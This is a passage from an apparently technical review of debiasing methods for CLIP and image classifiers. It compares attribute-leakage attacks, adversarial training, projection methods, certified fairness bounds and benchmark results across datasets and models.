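SFID left the attributes almost as easy to predict as before. SPD removed far more attribute information, but the test favours SPD because the attackers are linear, the same kind SPD uses to choose its directions. He et al. found that non-linear attackers recovered most of the attribute information that LEACE, another linear method, had left in CLIP embeddings.

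Debiasing methods can reduce skew in a particular search by similar amounts but leave very different amounts of leakage. In image searches on Flickr30K with the same CLIP model, average skew fell from 0.172 to 0.074 with SFID and to 0.070 with SPD at five directions, but an attacker could still predict gender with 94% accuracy after SFID and 68% after SPD. The skew results cover one set of captions, while the attacker's accuracy is relevant to every use of the embeddings, including untested ones.

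Zhao and colleagues also compared DeAR with Berg and colleagues' learned tokens on search and classification, but did not test whether an attacker could recover the attribute after either method. The tokens change only the text input, so attacking the image embeddings would not test their effect. A meaningful attack would use the similarity scores, both for the ten training queries and for new ones.

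### When removal takes out the wrong features

A successful attack indicates that training removed too little. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) argue in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that removal can also destroy the wrong information. Their argument covers any method guided by a probing classifier, which is trained to predict the attribute from a representation. It therefore applies to adversarial debiasing, where the adversary is such a classifier.

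In an ideal case, some coordinates carry the attribute, others carry the task, and the attribute coordinates alone identify everyone's group. Even then, the classifier with the widest margin between the groups can provably put weight on the task coordinates.

For example, suppose the first coordinate records profession and the second records gender. The men are at (1, 1) and (−1, 3), and the women are at (−1, −1) and (1, −3). The gender coordinate alone separates the groups, with the nearest people at a distance of 1 from the boundary. A boundary that weights both coordinates equally puts everyone at a distance of 1.41, so a classifier trained for the widest margin also uses profession.

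Null-space projection deletes the direction that this classifier uses. This moves the man at (1, 1) to (0, 0) and the woman at (1, −3) to (2, −2). Their profession coordinates, which were equal, now differ, so a classifier that used only profession would start to treat them differently. Repeating the deletion in this example would remove the only remaining dimension.

Kumar and colleagues prove that, in adversarial training, two encoders can hold the adversary to the same accuracy even though only one has stopped using the attribute. The other has a wider margin on the task, so training may well favour it. The proof assumes a frozen representation with neatly separated features, linear layers, and a correlation between task and attribute among the hardest cases, conditions that real networks may not meet.

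They therefore also ran experiments with RoBERTa, a pretrained language model. They measured a classifier's reliance on the attribute by its accuracy on people or texts that go against the usual correlation. If a classifier gets 60% of these right and one that ignores the attribute gets 80%, its spuriousness score is 1 − 60/80 = 0.25. When the task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the attribute was the presence of words such as "never", adversarial training lowered the score but left it well above zero. On two Twitter tasks it made no significant difference. In one test, it caused a classifier that had ignored the attribute to start using it.

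Null-space projection did more damage. In classifiers that did not use the attribute, it reduced accuracy on contradictions to 50% whenever task and attribute were correlated. A similar problem appears in the CLIP results for SPD, which is built on the same projection. Removing ten directions to hide age also cut a linear attacker's accuracy on gender from 94.7% to 55.5%, although removing five left it at 94.0%.

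Kumar and colleagues also object to treating every successful attack as a failure of removal. If task and attribute are correlated, legitimate task features predict the attribute, and a model may contain information about the attribute that it never uses. Whether this objection holds depends on the fairness criterion. All leakage matters under demographic parity, because any leakage permits a gap between groups in some decision, but equalized odds is affected only by leakage among people with the same true label.

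### Stronger adversaries and certified limits

Some researchers have stopped using adversaries for this purpose. *BLIND* (2022), a paper on removing bias without demographic labels, reports that an early attempt at adversarial training was "highly unstable and impractical". The paper instead compares its method with later removal methods, on the grounds that they handle leakage better than adversarial training. But attacks on Parikh and colleagues' oedema models suggest that a stronger adversary can work, though with drawbacks. The table gives the ranges over different settings, with one training run per setting.

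| | AUROC for oedema | Attacker's AUROC for sex |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.840 | 0.961 |
| Ensemble of adversaries | 0.812–0.828 | 0.521–0.771 |
| LEACE | 0.836–0.838 | 0.962–0.963 |
| Obliviator, applied after training | 0.749–0.759 | 0.500–0.514 |
| Releasing only a sex-blind risk score | 0.825–0.829 | 0.510–0.512 |

The ensemble's strongest setting hid sex almost completely on the test data but missed the target on the development data. Releasing a score instead of an embedding worked well, because one number gives an attacker little to use. But the score serves only one task, so it cannot be reused for others, which is what makes embeddings attractive.

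None of these results limits what a better attacker could do, but FARE does, because one can find the best possible adversary by counting each group's members in each cell of its decision tree. Jovanović and colleagues place confidence limits on the sizes of the groups, on their shares in each cell, and on the average over cells. Together these limits give an upper bound, with 95% confidence, on the parity gap of any later classifier.

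On health records with age as the protected attribute, one classifier built on FARE had an accuracy of 79.3% and a parity gap of 26.2 points, below the certified maximum of 39.1. Jovanović and colleagues then trained 24 more classifiers on the same representation, half of them to be as unfair as possible, and every gap stayed below the maximum. FARE's best accuracy was within 1.5 points of that of a model without debiasing. Certificates were often loose when the representation was used for new tasks, where the certified maximum could be 73 points even though the measured gap was 20 or less.

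FARE's experiments used only tabular data. Fair normalizing flows use reversible networks so that the distribution of embeddings can be estimated. They also come with a theoretical limit, but it depends on an accurate estimate. On chest X-rays, Parikh and colleagues' version reduced the attacker's AUROC for sex from 0.98 to about 0.62, which is still well above chance. For CLIP, counting still works if the system's final output has only a few values, such as "shortlist" or "reject". The resulting limit applies to decisions made from that output, not from the embedding.

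### How to run a leakage test

1. **Choose what to attack.** Give the attacker whatever later users will receive, whether embeddings, similarity scores or final outputs. If they receive both image and text features, attack them together.

2. **Separate the people.** Use different people to train the encoder, train the attackers, select the best attacker and measure its accuracy. Putting one writer's tweets or one patient's scans in two of these sets lets the attacker recognise individuals.

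3. **Freeze the model and train several kinds of attacker.** Parikh and colleagues used logistic regression, boosted decision trees and three neural networks. Linear attackers alone are not enough. In their tests, a version of LEACE held linear attackers near chance while non-linear ones reached an AUROC of 0.83 or more.

4. **Run controls.** Attack the original model to find out how much there was to remove. Attack with shuffled group labels, which should give chance accuracy. Then measure how well the true task labels alone predict the attribute, as Wang and colleagues did.

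5. **Measure leakage overall and within each true label.** In an appendix, Elazar and Goldberg state that hiding an attribute in balanced data also guarantees equalized odds. It guarantees only demographic parity, since an embedding can reveal gender among doctors and among non-doctors while revealing nothing overall.

6. **Convert the result into a gap, with its uncertainty.** Use balanced accuracy, because the formula 2 × BA − 1 doesn't apply to AUROC. With 10,000 test people in two equal groups, an accuracy of 56% has a margin of error of about 1 point, so the attacker's own gap lies between about 10 and 14 points. With 500 people it could be anywhere from 3 to 21. Even a precise estimate is only a minimum for the worst gap, because a better attacker might exist.

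7. **Repeat the test on a new source of data.** Test the existing attackers there, and also train new ones, since different clues may reveal the attribute.

8. **Measure task accuracy and the actual disparities as well.** A model that gives everyone the same output passes every leakage test. A useful further check is to apply the debiasing method to a classifier that already ignores the attribute, and confirm that it still does afterwards.

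## Do the gains carry over to new data, attributes and tasks?

A perfect adversary limits the gap between groups only for decisions computed from the adversary's own input, and only for people like those in the training data. CLIP's users regularly work outside these conditions when they write queries that weren't used in training, search other photo collections, and build classifiers and assistants on the image embeddings.

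### What the adversary's input covers

Berg and colleagues gave their adversary ten similarity scores per photograph, one for each training query. If no adversary could predict the protected attribute from those scores, none could predict it from another score calculated from them. This would cover any new query whose embedding is a weighted sum of the ten training queries' embeddings, because its score is the same weighted sum of their scores, apart from a rescaling. But ten embeddings span at most 10 of the 512 dimensions in which queries can differ. "A clever person" probably lies close to that span, because "a smart person" is one of the ten, but "a nurse" may lie far outside it.

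Berg and colleagues tested 33 trait words, 23 of which were not used in training, and the average skew still fell by about half. In Hirota and colleagues' tests, the debiasing tokens reduced bias much less for occupations and activities.

The tokens have no effect without a text query. A company that trains a hiring classifier on CLIP's image embeddings gets the same embeddings with or without them, and so does a developer who connects the image encoder to an assistant. An adversary that reads the image features, like AdFair-CLIP's, could in principle protect these uses. The image side matters a good deal to CLIP's bias. In *Freeze and Reveal*, debiasing only the image encoder, without an adversary, left a gender gap of 0.00 in one setting and 0.08 in another, compared with 0.00 and 0.07 after debiasing the whole model.

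### What no representation can guarantee

How well an adversary debiases an embedding still depends on the training population. Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) proved in *Impossibility results for fair representations* that no useful representation can ensure demographic parity for every population. If a rule gives some people a yes and others a no, then some people in one group must get a yes and some in the other must get a no. In a population made up of only these people, the gap between the two groups' yes rates is 100 percentage points.

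Less extreme changes also break parity. Suppose a representation records only whether a person wears glasses. In the training data, 80% of people over 40 and 20% of younger people wear them, and half of each gender is over 40. Half of the women and half of the men therefore wear glasses, so no decision based on the representation can have a gap between genders. At another hospital, 90% of the women but only 10% of the men are over 40. There, 74% of the women and 26% of the men wear glasses, and a rule that selects people with glasses has a gap of 48 points, although the encoder hasn't changed.

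This is compatible with a perfect adversary's guarantee, which applies to only one population. Lechner and colleagues accept that demographic parity is achievable for a known, fixed population. Their result also allows for any change in the population, however unlikely. A small change does limited damage, because the gap between the two groups' selection rates can grow by at most the sum of the changes in those rates. In the example, each rate moved by 24 points.

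Demographic parity compares rates within groups, so a change in the groups' relative sizes doesn't break it. One of their illustrations misleadingly suggests otherwise by contrasting a training set of 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from the other with a bank branch that has 80 and 37 applicants. The guarantee fails only if the branch's applicants differ from the training set within a group, as the ages did in the example.

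Equalized odds on one task may not carry over to another, even when the population stays the same. Suppose 60% of a hospital's men and 40% of its women are doctors, and a second task is to find staff who work nights. Half of each gender works nights, regardless of profession. If a representation supports a perfect doctor classifier, which satisfies equalized odds, someone could also use that classifier to pick night staff. It would find 60% of the men who work nights and 40% of the women, a gap of 20 percentage points in true positive rates.

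Lechner and colleagues prove more generally that if two tasks differ and the groups' base rates are unequal in at least one of them, no representation can both allow perfect accuracy on the two tasks and make every classifier built on it satisfy equalized odds on them. The theorem needs an exception for a task and its exact opposite, such as finding doctors and finding non-doctors. A perfectly accurate classifier for night staff still satisfies equalized odds, so the theorem rules out guaranteed protection against careless or hostile users but doesn't show that users with accurate classifiers will treat people unfairly.

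*Fair Representation* (2021) shows that a representation can guarantee several kinds of group fairness for unknown tasks. The guarantee is exact when base rates are equal across groups and only approximate when they differ.

Adding features can also undo a fairness guarantee. Lechner and colleagues prove that two sets of features can each be perfectly fair but allow the largest possible gap when combined, as with the matching face and voice bits described earlier. An employer who adds application forms to debiased photograph embeddings would need to test the combination.

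### New photographs and a new attribute

Berg and colleagues trained tokens on one face dataset to reduce gender bias and tested them on another. They also tested whether the same tokens reduced skew by race. The scores after debiasing are calculated from the percentages they reported.

| Trained on | Tested on | MaxSkew@1000 | Change in MaxSkew | Change in NDKL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace, gender | FairFace, gender | 0.233 → 0.073 | −69% | −73% |
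| FairFace, gender | UTKFace, gender | 0.034 → 0.021 | −37% | +17% |
| UTKFace, gender | UTKFace, gender | 0.034 → 0.022 | −35% | −3% |
| UTKFace, gender | FairFace, gender | 0.233 → 0.213 | −8% | +4% |
| FairFace, gender | FairFace, race | 0.549 → 0.332 | −40% | −45% |

The percentage changes for UTKFace mean little, because there was hardly any skew to remove. With a target of one half, a MaxSkew of 0.034 for a single query means one gender makes up about 517 of the top thousand images, and 0.021 means about 511. The 17% rise in NDKL is an increase of only 0.002. The baseline also depends on the test, since the baseline Han and colleagues report for UTKFace is more than three times as high.

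Training on UTKFace and testing on FairFace is more informative because the original skew on FairFace was large. The tokens reduced the larger gender's share only from about 63% to 62%. Berg and colleagues suggest that training on FairFace generalises better because its training set is about four times as large. They say this needs confirmation, which their table can't provide because the original skew on UTKFace was small.

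Racial skew falls more. For a single query where seven groups have equal targets of 14% each, the most over-represented group would fall from about 25% of the top thousand results to 20%. Berg and colleagues find this encouraging because more photographs are labelled for gender than for race.

However, these results appear to come from the tokens trained without the contrastive loss, because the 69% reduction on FairFace matches that version. Those tokens also made searches much less accurate, which can reduce skew on any attribute, so the racial skew may have fallen partly for that reason. The test therefore doesn't show how well the gains carry over for the more usable version, which was trained with both losses.

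In *Evaluating the Fairness of Discriminative Foundation Models in Computer Vision* (2023), Ali, Kleindessner and colleagues tested the released tokens on Flickr30K, which has everyday photographs instead of cropped faces. Unlike the other methods in the comparison, the tokens didn't reduce the demographic parity gap between men and women in image search. Ali and colleagues suggest that training put too little weight on debiasing, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Hoepfinger found that the released model roughly halved skew on FairFace. The tokens did reduce skew on Flickr30K when Lian and colleagues tested them with a larger CLIP model.

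Bias can vary between kinds of photograph even within one collection. Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025), in *From Global to Local*, compared 29 versions of CLIP by how evenly they found the right captions for images of different groups. They then sorted the images into clusters, such as sports scenes and people with guitars, and measured the bias again in each. The model with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall had the highest bias on the guitar photographs. Across models, the correlation between overall gender bias and bias within a cluster was 0.59 for watermarked photographs, but only −0.01 for sports scenes and −0.12 for guitar photographs. Some clusters may have had little more than 100 images, so noise probably weakened these correlations. Even so, low overall bias is weak evidence of low bias on a particular kind of photograph.

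### Other versions of CLIP

In *Data Matters Most*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) retrained Berg and colleagues' tokens and SANER on four OpenCLIP models. OpenCLIP models use CLIP's design but are trained on LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. Two of the four are ViT-B/32 models and two are the larger ViT-L/14, with one of each size trained on 400 million image-text pairs and the other on 2 billion. Al Sahili and colleagues also tested Biased-prompts, which projects the attribute out of text embeddings.

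Their "Max Skew" is the relative difference between two groups' rates of receiving a label, which is not the same measure as MaxSkew@k. If a model labels 12% of one group and 8% of another as criminal, the score is (12 − 8)/8 = 0.5. For race, they average the score over all pairs of groups. The table gives scores for crime-related labels, with gender first and race second.

| Photographs, model, training pairs | Original | Berg and colleagues' tokens | SANER | Biased-prompts |
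|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace, B/32, 400M | 0.45 / 1.64 | 0.71 / 1.51 | 0.21 / 1.49 | 0.47 / 1.75 |
| FairFace, B/32, 2B | 1.07 / 1.30 | 1.12 / 1.51 | 1.89 / 0.90 | 0.59 / 1.95 |
| FairFace, L/14, 400M | 2.18 / 2.76 | 2.23 / 2.14 | 2.84 / 1.85 | 0.12 / 4.31 |
| FairFace, L/14, 2B | 2.65 / 4.02 | 1.96 / 6.64 | 1.92 / 2.93 | 0.79 / 6.84 |
| PATA, B/32, 400M | 1.86 / 0.69 | 1.78 / 0.93 | 1.21 / 1.05 | 0.75 / 0.94 |
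| PATA, B/32, 2B | 1.98 / 1.34 | 1.12 / 1.66 | 1.50 / 1.41 | 0.07 / 2.43 |
| PATA, L/14, 400M | 3.10 / 2.18 | 2.28 / 2.21 | 3.70 / 1.84 | 0.21 / 2.53 |
| PATA, L/14, 2B | 1.24 / 4.64 | 1.07 / 5.33 | 1.26 / 5.00 | 0.16 / 3.48 |

With the adversarially trained tokens, gender skew fell in five of the eight rows, but racial skew rose in six. The worst case was the larger model trained on 2 billion pairs, where racial skew on FairFace rose from 4.02 to 6.64. Al Sahili and colleagues conclude that the tokens and SANER reduce racial skew in OpenCLIP more reliably than Biased-prompts does. The comparison is fair, since Biased-prompts raised racial skew in seven rows, but this wording makes the tokens sound more effective than they were.

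They also measured associations with traits of warmth ("communion") and competence ("agency"). Across these traits and crime, there are 48 comparisons of gender or racial skew between the original models and the models with tokens. Skew fell in 22, rose in 23 and stayed the same in 3. On PATA, gender skew fell in 11 of 12 comparisons, while racial skew rose in 10 of 12. This pattern would make sense if the adversary predicted gender, as in Berg and colleagues' main experiments. The PATA results also make it seem less likely that debiasing for gender also reduces racial skew.

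The effect of Biased-prompts can depend heavily on model size. On OpenAI's CLIP models, it cut gender skew for crime labels on PATA from 1.09 to 0.16 with the smaller model but raised it from 0.20 to 3.47 with the larger one. Al Sahili and colleagues didn't run the tokens or SANER on these models, saying the weights are closed, but the weights are public and Berg and colleagues trained their tokens on one of them. The new token results therefore concern transfer to OpenCLIP and don't contradict Berg and colleagues' original experiment.

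The size of these changes should be treated with caution because the score divides by the smaller of two rates, and those rates can be very low. The original larger model trained on 2 billion pairs gave crime-related labels to only about 3% of FairFace images. Each race group has about 1,560 images. If one group's rate is 4% and another's is 1%, the score is 3. If the second rate falls to 0.5%, a change of only about eight images, the score rises to 7. The results table also repeats identical values for different models in the columns for negative trait labels, which suggests copying errors. For both reasons, the lack of a consistent improvement is more credible than any single figure.

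The best place to intervene can also change with the model. *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* applied DebiasLens, a method without an adversary, to two versions of CLIP. Correcting the text encoder reduced skew more in ViT-B/16, but correcting the image encoder worked better in a larger model with higher image resolution. Correcting both encoders gave results between the two, so a developer can't assume that it will work better than correcting one.

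### From search to classification and captions

Ali and colleagues also tested the released tokens on zero-shot classification, having CLIP choose between pairs of labels such as "doctor" and "nurse". The photographs had no reliable occupation labels, so the researchers measured demographic parity. The tokens did not reduce the gap between men and women on Flickr30K, although most of the other methods did.

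The effect on accuracy also varied by task. With the tokens, CLIP's accuracy changed from 63.8% to 63.2% on ImageNet, from 65.6% to 64.7% on car models and from 87.0% to 87.3% on types of food. The largest drop, from 85.7% to 82.9%, was on VOC, another object recognition test, so a developer who checked only ImageNet would miss it.

Ali and colleagues trained a captioning system that passes CLIP's image embeddings to a language model, GPT-2. Berg and colleagues' tokens can't affect this system because it uses no text query. Its captions contained clear stereotypes, such as describing a man repairing a car as "fixing a car" and a woman doing the same as "kneeling over a car". In one set of photographs of chefs, "chef" appeared in 36% of the captions for men and 17% of those for women, with gender guessed by CLIP. Standard measures of caption quality were no different for men and women, so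 equal scores don't rule out stereotyped captions.

Ali and colleagues tried gender-neutral training captions, both alone and combined with non-adversarial methods that edit image embeddings. With the combination, captions of women included more medical terms, and in one case "nurse" became "doctor". They checked only a few handpicked images, so these examples don't show how often such changes occur.

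The gains from some methods that change the embeddings carry over to another task. *FairCLIP* (2022), an earlier paper unrelated to the glaucoma method of the same name, reports that a model debiased for image search also treated men and women more alike when choosing between opposite labels. But both tests measure associations. Error rates are a harder test, because making search results more balanced doesn't necessarily make classification errors more equal.

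In a study by Zhao and colleagues, SFID, which neutralises the coordinates that reveal most about a protected attribute, more than halved skew in image search on Flickr30K. But when Lian and colleagues applied it to a ResNet50 version of CLIP that was classifying people in FACET photographs, the average equalized-odds gap by gender was 9.4 points, compared with 9.3 without it. Classification got worse, with F1 falling from 59.2 to 50.8. The two studies may have used different CLIP models, so the comparison isn't exact.

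### Does bias in the embeddings predict disparity in use?

Testing every use of a model takes a lot of work. Testing only the embeddings would be a useful shortcut if models with less biased embeddings also produced smaller disparities.

*Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025) measured bias in 131 CLIP models with embedding association tests, which compare how close two groups are to pleasant and unpleasant words or images. The effect size is the difference between the groups' average scores, divided by the scores' standard deviation. If women average 0.02 and men average 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.02, the effect size is 0.5.

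The paper reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.8 between bias and "downstream performance", meaning accuracy on 35 classification and retrieval tasks. These don't show whether reductions in bias carry over to new tasks, because accuracy doesn't measure disparity between groups. The strongest correlations come from tests that don't involve people, which measure whether models associate pleasantness more with flowers than with insects (0.56) and more with musical instruments than with weapons (0.78). A strong association is arguably correct in these tests. For race, the correlation was 0.35 when the test used only images. For gender, it was −0.51 and −0.27 in two settings. Most of the other correlations for race and age were not significant.

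The study also found that the choice of training dataset had a significant effect on bias, while architecture, model size and dataset size did not. Models trained on data that another neural network had selected for quality had effect sizes 0.61 higher than models trained on CC12M, a dataset whose creators had replaced people's names with a generic word. If training data affects bias this much, a correction tuned on one CLIP model may well work poorly on another, which is consistent with Al Sahili and colleagues' mixed results.

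Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*. For each face, they measured whether its embedding was closer to 25 very positive or 25 very negative words. They then had the model retrieve the 500 best-matching words from about 20,000 and averaged how positive they were. The two measures had an average correlation of 0.83 across 114 analyses, which covered three models and six groups.

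This is strong evidence that biased embeddings produce biased search results when a model is used without further training. But the result is partly expected because both measures use the same similarity scores, so a face whose embedding is close to negative words will also retrieve negative words. The correlations also compare images or texts within a model, so they don't show that a model with less overall bias will have smaller disparities.

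Further training seems to weaken the link between bias in a CLIP model and bias in an assistant built from it. Ramos and colleagues chose ten CLIP models with similar accuracy but different levels of bias and built an assistant from each. They kept CLIP and the language model frozen and trained only a small network to connect them, using the same data every time. They compared bias in the original CLIP models with bias in the assistants' answers and captions. None of the 28 correlations was statistically significant, and the strongest was 0.61 (p = 0.06).

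Ramos and colleagues explain this by convergence. Each connecting network has to translate CLIP's embeddings into a form that the same language model can use, so the translated embeddings become alike. The average similarity between models, measured by how they arrange the same set of images, rose from 0.940 to 0.994. The explanation is plausible, but they overstate their evidence when they say they have proved it and that CLIP's original bias is largely irrelevant. With only ten models, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, so the study could easily miss a moderate one. Similar embeddings can also still differ in the small ways that produce a disparity.

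The result is also consistent with the guarantee from a perfect adversary. A connecting network can use only the information in CLIP's embeddings, so if these contained no information about gender, neither would the network's output to the language model. But the ten models differed in skew and in how well they performed for each group, and neither measures leakage. Attackers can easily predict gender from ordinary CLIP embeddings, so all ten models probably gave the assistant plenty of information about gender. To test the guarantee, researchers would have to build the same assistant on an original encoder and on one from which attackers can no longer recover gender. Ramos and colleagues' comparison had no debiased encoder.

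## Does it do better than ordinary training or simpler methods?

Most of the results so far compare a debiased model with the same model before debiasing. A developer choosing a method also needs to know whether ordinary training, done with equal care, or some simpler method would have narrowed the gap as much.

### How a weak baseline creates a gain

The results of ordinary training depend on choices such as the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Many fairness papers use one optimiser for every dataset and method, sometimes without tuning the learning rate.

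Whether adversarial training appears to beat ordinary training can depend on the optimiser used for the baseline. Tan and colleagues trained an image model on FairFace with two common optimisers and compared its accuracy for women and men. The gap was 1.86 percentage points with SGD and 0.87 with Adam. With LAFTR, an adversarial method for reusable embeddings, it was 1.76. LAFTR therefore slightly reduced the gap compared with SGD but roughly doubled it compared with Adam. On five of the study's seven datasets, LAFTR's gap falls between the SGD and Adam gaps.

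Reporting only the best of several runs also biases the comparison. On FACET, the gap under ordinary training had a standard deviation of 1.13 points across five runs. If researchers ran a debiasing method that had no effect ten times and reported the run with the smallest gap on the test images, their figure would on average be about 1.7 points below that of a single ordinary run.

### Equal tuning and a no-harm rule

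NH-Fair, a benchmark by Tan and colleagues, compares ordinary training with 13 other methods. Each method gets 100 to 200 tuning runs on each dataset and starts from the same small pretrained network. Four of the seven datasets contain photographs of people, and two contain images of skin conditions. The seventh, Waterbirds, shows birds on land or water backgrounds, and the background stands in for the protected attribute.

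The ordinary model used as the baseline has to be good for both groups, so NH-Fair picks the one whose accuracies are closest to the highest that any run reached for each group. Suppose those highest accuracies are 90% for men and 84% for women. A model that scores 89% and 83% is 1.4 points away in straight-line distance, and one that scores 90% and 81% is 3 points away. NH-Fair picks the first, although the second has the higher overall accuracy if three quarters of the people are men.

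The no-harm rule then requires that a debiased model h has no higher error than the baseline in any group a:

$$R_a(h)\le R_a(h_{\text{ordinary}})\quad\text{for every } a$$

Tan and colleagues prefer the tuned version of each method that has the smallest accuracy gap among those that meet this rule. If none meets it, they accept one that helps the worse-off group but harms the better-off group, and as a last resort one that harms both. They choose using validation images, then check whether the result holds on test images.

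### LAFTR against tuned ordinary training

The table shows the change from tuned ordinary training to LAFTR, averaged over five runs. Figures are percentages or percentage points. For the two skin datasets, the first three numeric columns use AUROC instead of accuracy.

| Dataset: task, groups | Overall | Worse-off group | Gap | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA: wavy hair, gender | 86.57 → 86.55 | 83.76 → 83.67 | 6.76 → 6.93 | 18.1 → 18.9 |
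| UTKFace: gender, race | 92.75 → 93.17 | 91.78 → 92.05 | 2.26 → 2.61 | 2.4 → 2.6 |
| FairFace: race, gender | 66.76 → 66.44 | 66.34 → 65.60 | 0.87 → 1.76 | 3.8 → 5.3 |
| FACET: visible face, gender | 67.55 → 70.74 | 64.25 → 68.60 | 4.31 → 2.82 | 3.5 → 3.6 |
| HAM10000: malignancy, age | 88.35 → 86.71 | 84.67 → 81.68 | 4.11 → 6.18 | 13.2 → 6.7 |
| Fitzpatrick17k: malignancy, skin type | 89.74 → 90.95 | 88.39 → 89.67 | 2.92 → 2.87 | 5.1 → 6.3 |
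| Waterbirds: bird type, background | 85.63 → 85.72 | 84.20 → 83.94 | 2.87 → 3.56 | 33.5 → 31.8 |

LAFTR narrowed the accuracy or AUROC gap on two of the seven datasets, and the equalized-odds gap on two others. Under the no-harm rule, both groups gained on UTKFace, FACET and Fitzpatrick17k, and both lost on HAM10000. On the other three datasets, the better-off group gained and the worse-off group lost, the opposite of what debiasing is meant to do. The test result matched the validation result on only three datasets, so a developer couldn't have predicted the outcome from validation.

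The best result, on FACET, is also the least reliable. LAFTR's accuracy there had a standard deviation of 7.49 points, compared with 0.37 for ordinary training. Four runs near 67.4% and one near 84% would give almost exactly the reported mean and deviation, so a single run may account for the whole gain. The task is also a poor test, because about 67% of the images show no visible face and a model that always answered "no" would do about as well as ordinary training did.

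Tan and colleagues conclude that most debiasing methods do not significantly outperform well-tuned ordinary training. However, their significance test is weak and could have missed a real advantage. It ranks 13 methods on seven datasets, and by its standard formula, two methods' average ranks must differ by nearly seven places to count as significantly different.

The selection rule may also disadvantage LAFTR, because a rule that favours accuracy will tend to pick settings in which the adversary has little influence. LAFTR also aims to produce embeddings that are safe for other people to reuse, but NH-Fair includes no attack on the embeddings. It tests whether the adversary helps with a single known task, and in that test LAFTR took 46% more computing time than ordinary training and had no consistent benefit.

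### Levelling down

On HAM10000, the task is to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones, and the groups are younger and older patients. LAFTR roughly halved the equalized-odds gap, to 6.7 points from either 13.2 or 11.8 under ordinary training (Tan and colleagues report both figures). But the model also got worse at recognising cancer in both groups, which the gap alone does not show. AUROC fell from 84.67 to 81.68 for the worse-off group and from about 88.8 to 87.9 for the better-off one.

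This is possible because AUROC measures how well a model ranks lesions, while equalized odds depends on which ones it flags. Suppose a model catches 70% of the malignant lesions in one age group and 50% in the other. If it flags fewer lesions overall, it may catch 35% and 30%. The gap in true positive rates shrinks from 20 points to 5, but more cancers go undetected in both groups. A penalty method called MCDP reduced the equalized-odds gap further on the same data, to 0.5 points, but its AUROC was 5.4 points below that of ordinary training.

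On HAM10000, the worse-off group's AUROC was 3 points lower under LAFTR than under ordinary training. This difference could be partly luck, because the standard deviation between runs was 2.0 points under ordinary training and 3.6 under LAFTR. The AUROC gap between groups also widened under LAFTR, from 4.11 to 6.18, so there is no good reason to prefer the debiased model on this dataset.

Tan and colleagues argue that accepting worse performance for the sake of fairness in medicine violates a doctor's duties to help patients and avoid harming them. The argument is convincing where diagnosing one patient correctly doesn't make another's diagnosis worse. It doesn't apply to a ranked search, where women can only gain places in the top hundred if men lose them. A rule against reducing any group's share of the results would forbid any correction there.

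### Augmentation, a direct penalty and earlier comparisons

RandAugment did best under the no-harm rule, although it wasn't designed for fairness and uses no demographic labels. It makes random changes to the training images, such as rotating or shifting them. Tan and colleagues left out colour changes because these could alter skin tone. They found that overall accuracy rose on all seven datasets, and they count both groups as unharmed on every one, though the worse-off group's AUROC on HAM10000 stayed level.

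RandAugment also beat LAFTR on overall accuracy, the worse-off group's accuracy and the gap between groups on six of the seven datasets, all but FACET. Compared with ordinary training, it made the models better for every group, but it widened the gap in accuracy or AUROC on five datasets and narrowed the equalized-odds gap on four. Tan and colleagues therefore go too far in claiming that it consistently improves parity.

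A developer who wants smaller disparities can penalise them directly. GapReg does this by adding the measured disparity to the training loss. Madras and colleagues had noted that this is equivalent to using an optimal adversary that receives only yes-or-no predictions. GapReg had a smaller equalized-odds gap than LAFTR on all seven datasets. On CelebA, the gap was 6.1 points, compared with 18.1 for ordinary training and 18.9 for LAFTR. However, GapReg also lowered accuracy. By the no-harm rule, it harmed both groups on five datasets and never helped both.

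Adversaries also did poorly in earlier comparisons. In the colour and greyscale test by Wang, Qinami and colleagues, an adversary lowered accuracy, and the best method gave each group its own classifier on shared features. A similar method did badly in NH-Fair, with 74.6% accuracy on Waterbirds compared with 85.6% for ordinary training, so success on one artificial dataset is a poor guide to performance on other tasks. MEDFAIR, a 2023 benchmark for medical images by Zong and colleagues, found that none of the debiasing methods it tested, including LAFTR, significantly improved fairness over ordinary training.

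### CLIP and assistants in the same benchmark

NH-Fair tested LAFTR only on image classifiers, so its results don't directly show how an adversary would perform on CLIP. Tan and colleagues did test CLIP, along with two versions of it debiased without an adversary and several open assistants released in 2024 and 2025. The first debiased version, FairerCLIP, learns new image and text embeddings. The second, SFID, neutralises the coordinates that best predict an attribute. Each table cell gives accuracy followed by the accuracy gap.

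| | Tuned image model | CLIP | FairerCLIP | CLIP with SFID | Qwen2.5-VL 72B | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 86.6 / 6.8 | 74.1 / 16.0 | 73.8 / 15.6 | 72.1 / 13.7 | 68.8 / 4.7 | 74.0 / 4.5 | 83.7 / 7.6 |
| UTKFace | 92.8 / 2.3 | 96.7 / 1.9 | 96.8 / 1.7 | 96.7 / 1.6 | 96.8 / 2.4 | 97.3 / 0.9 | 97.0 / 1.7 |
| FairFace | 66.8 / 0.9 | 57.4 / 0.3 | 56.8 / 0.9 | 52.7 / 2.4 | 65.6 / 1.8 | 59.4 / 5.7 | 56.5 / 6.4 |

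The image model had labelled training examples for each task, while CLIP and the assistants had only a written description or question. Even so, the debiased versions of CLIP did little to improve fairness. FairerCLIP barely changed the gap on CelebA. SFID narrowed it by 2.3 points, but again by levelling down, since accuracy fell by 1.1 points for the worse-off group and 3.4 points for the better-off one. On FairFace, both methods widened the gap.

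The FACET and medical results for CLIP are not informative, because small gaps mean little when a model performs poorly. CLIP scored 33% on FACET, which a model would get by labelling every image as showing a visible face, and its AUROC on HAM10000 was 52, close to chance.

Larger versions of the assistants were not consistently fairer. Averaged over five datasets, LLaVA-1.6's accuracy gap grew from 3.9 points with 7 billion parameters to 7.3 with 34 billion. Gemma 3's gap fell from 10.5 points with 4 billion parameters to 2.1 with 12 billion, then rose to 3.2 with 27 billion. Tan and colleagues recommend comparing model families before paying for a larger model.

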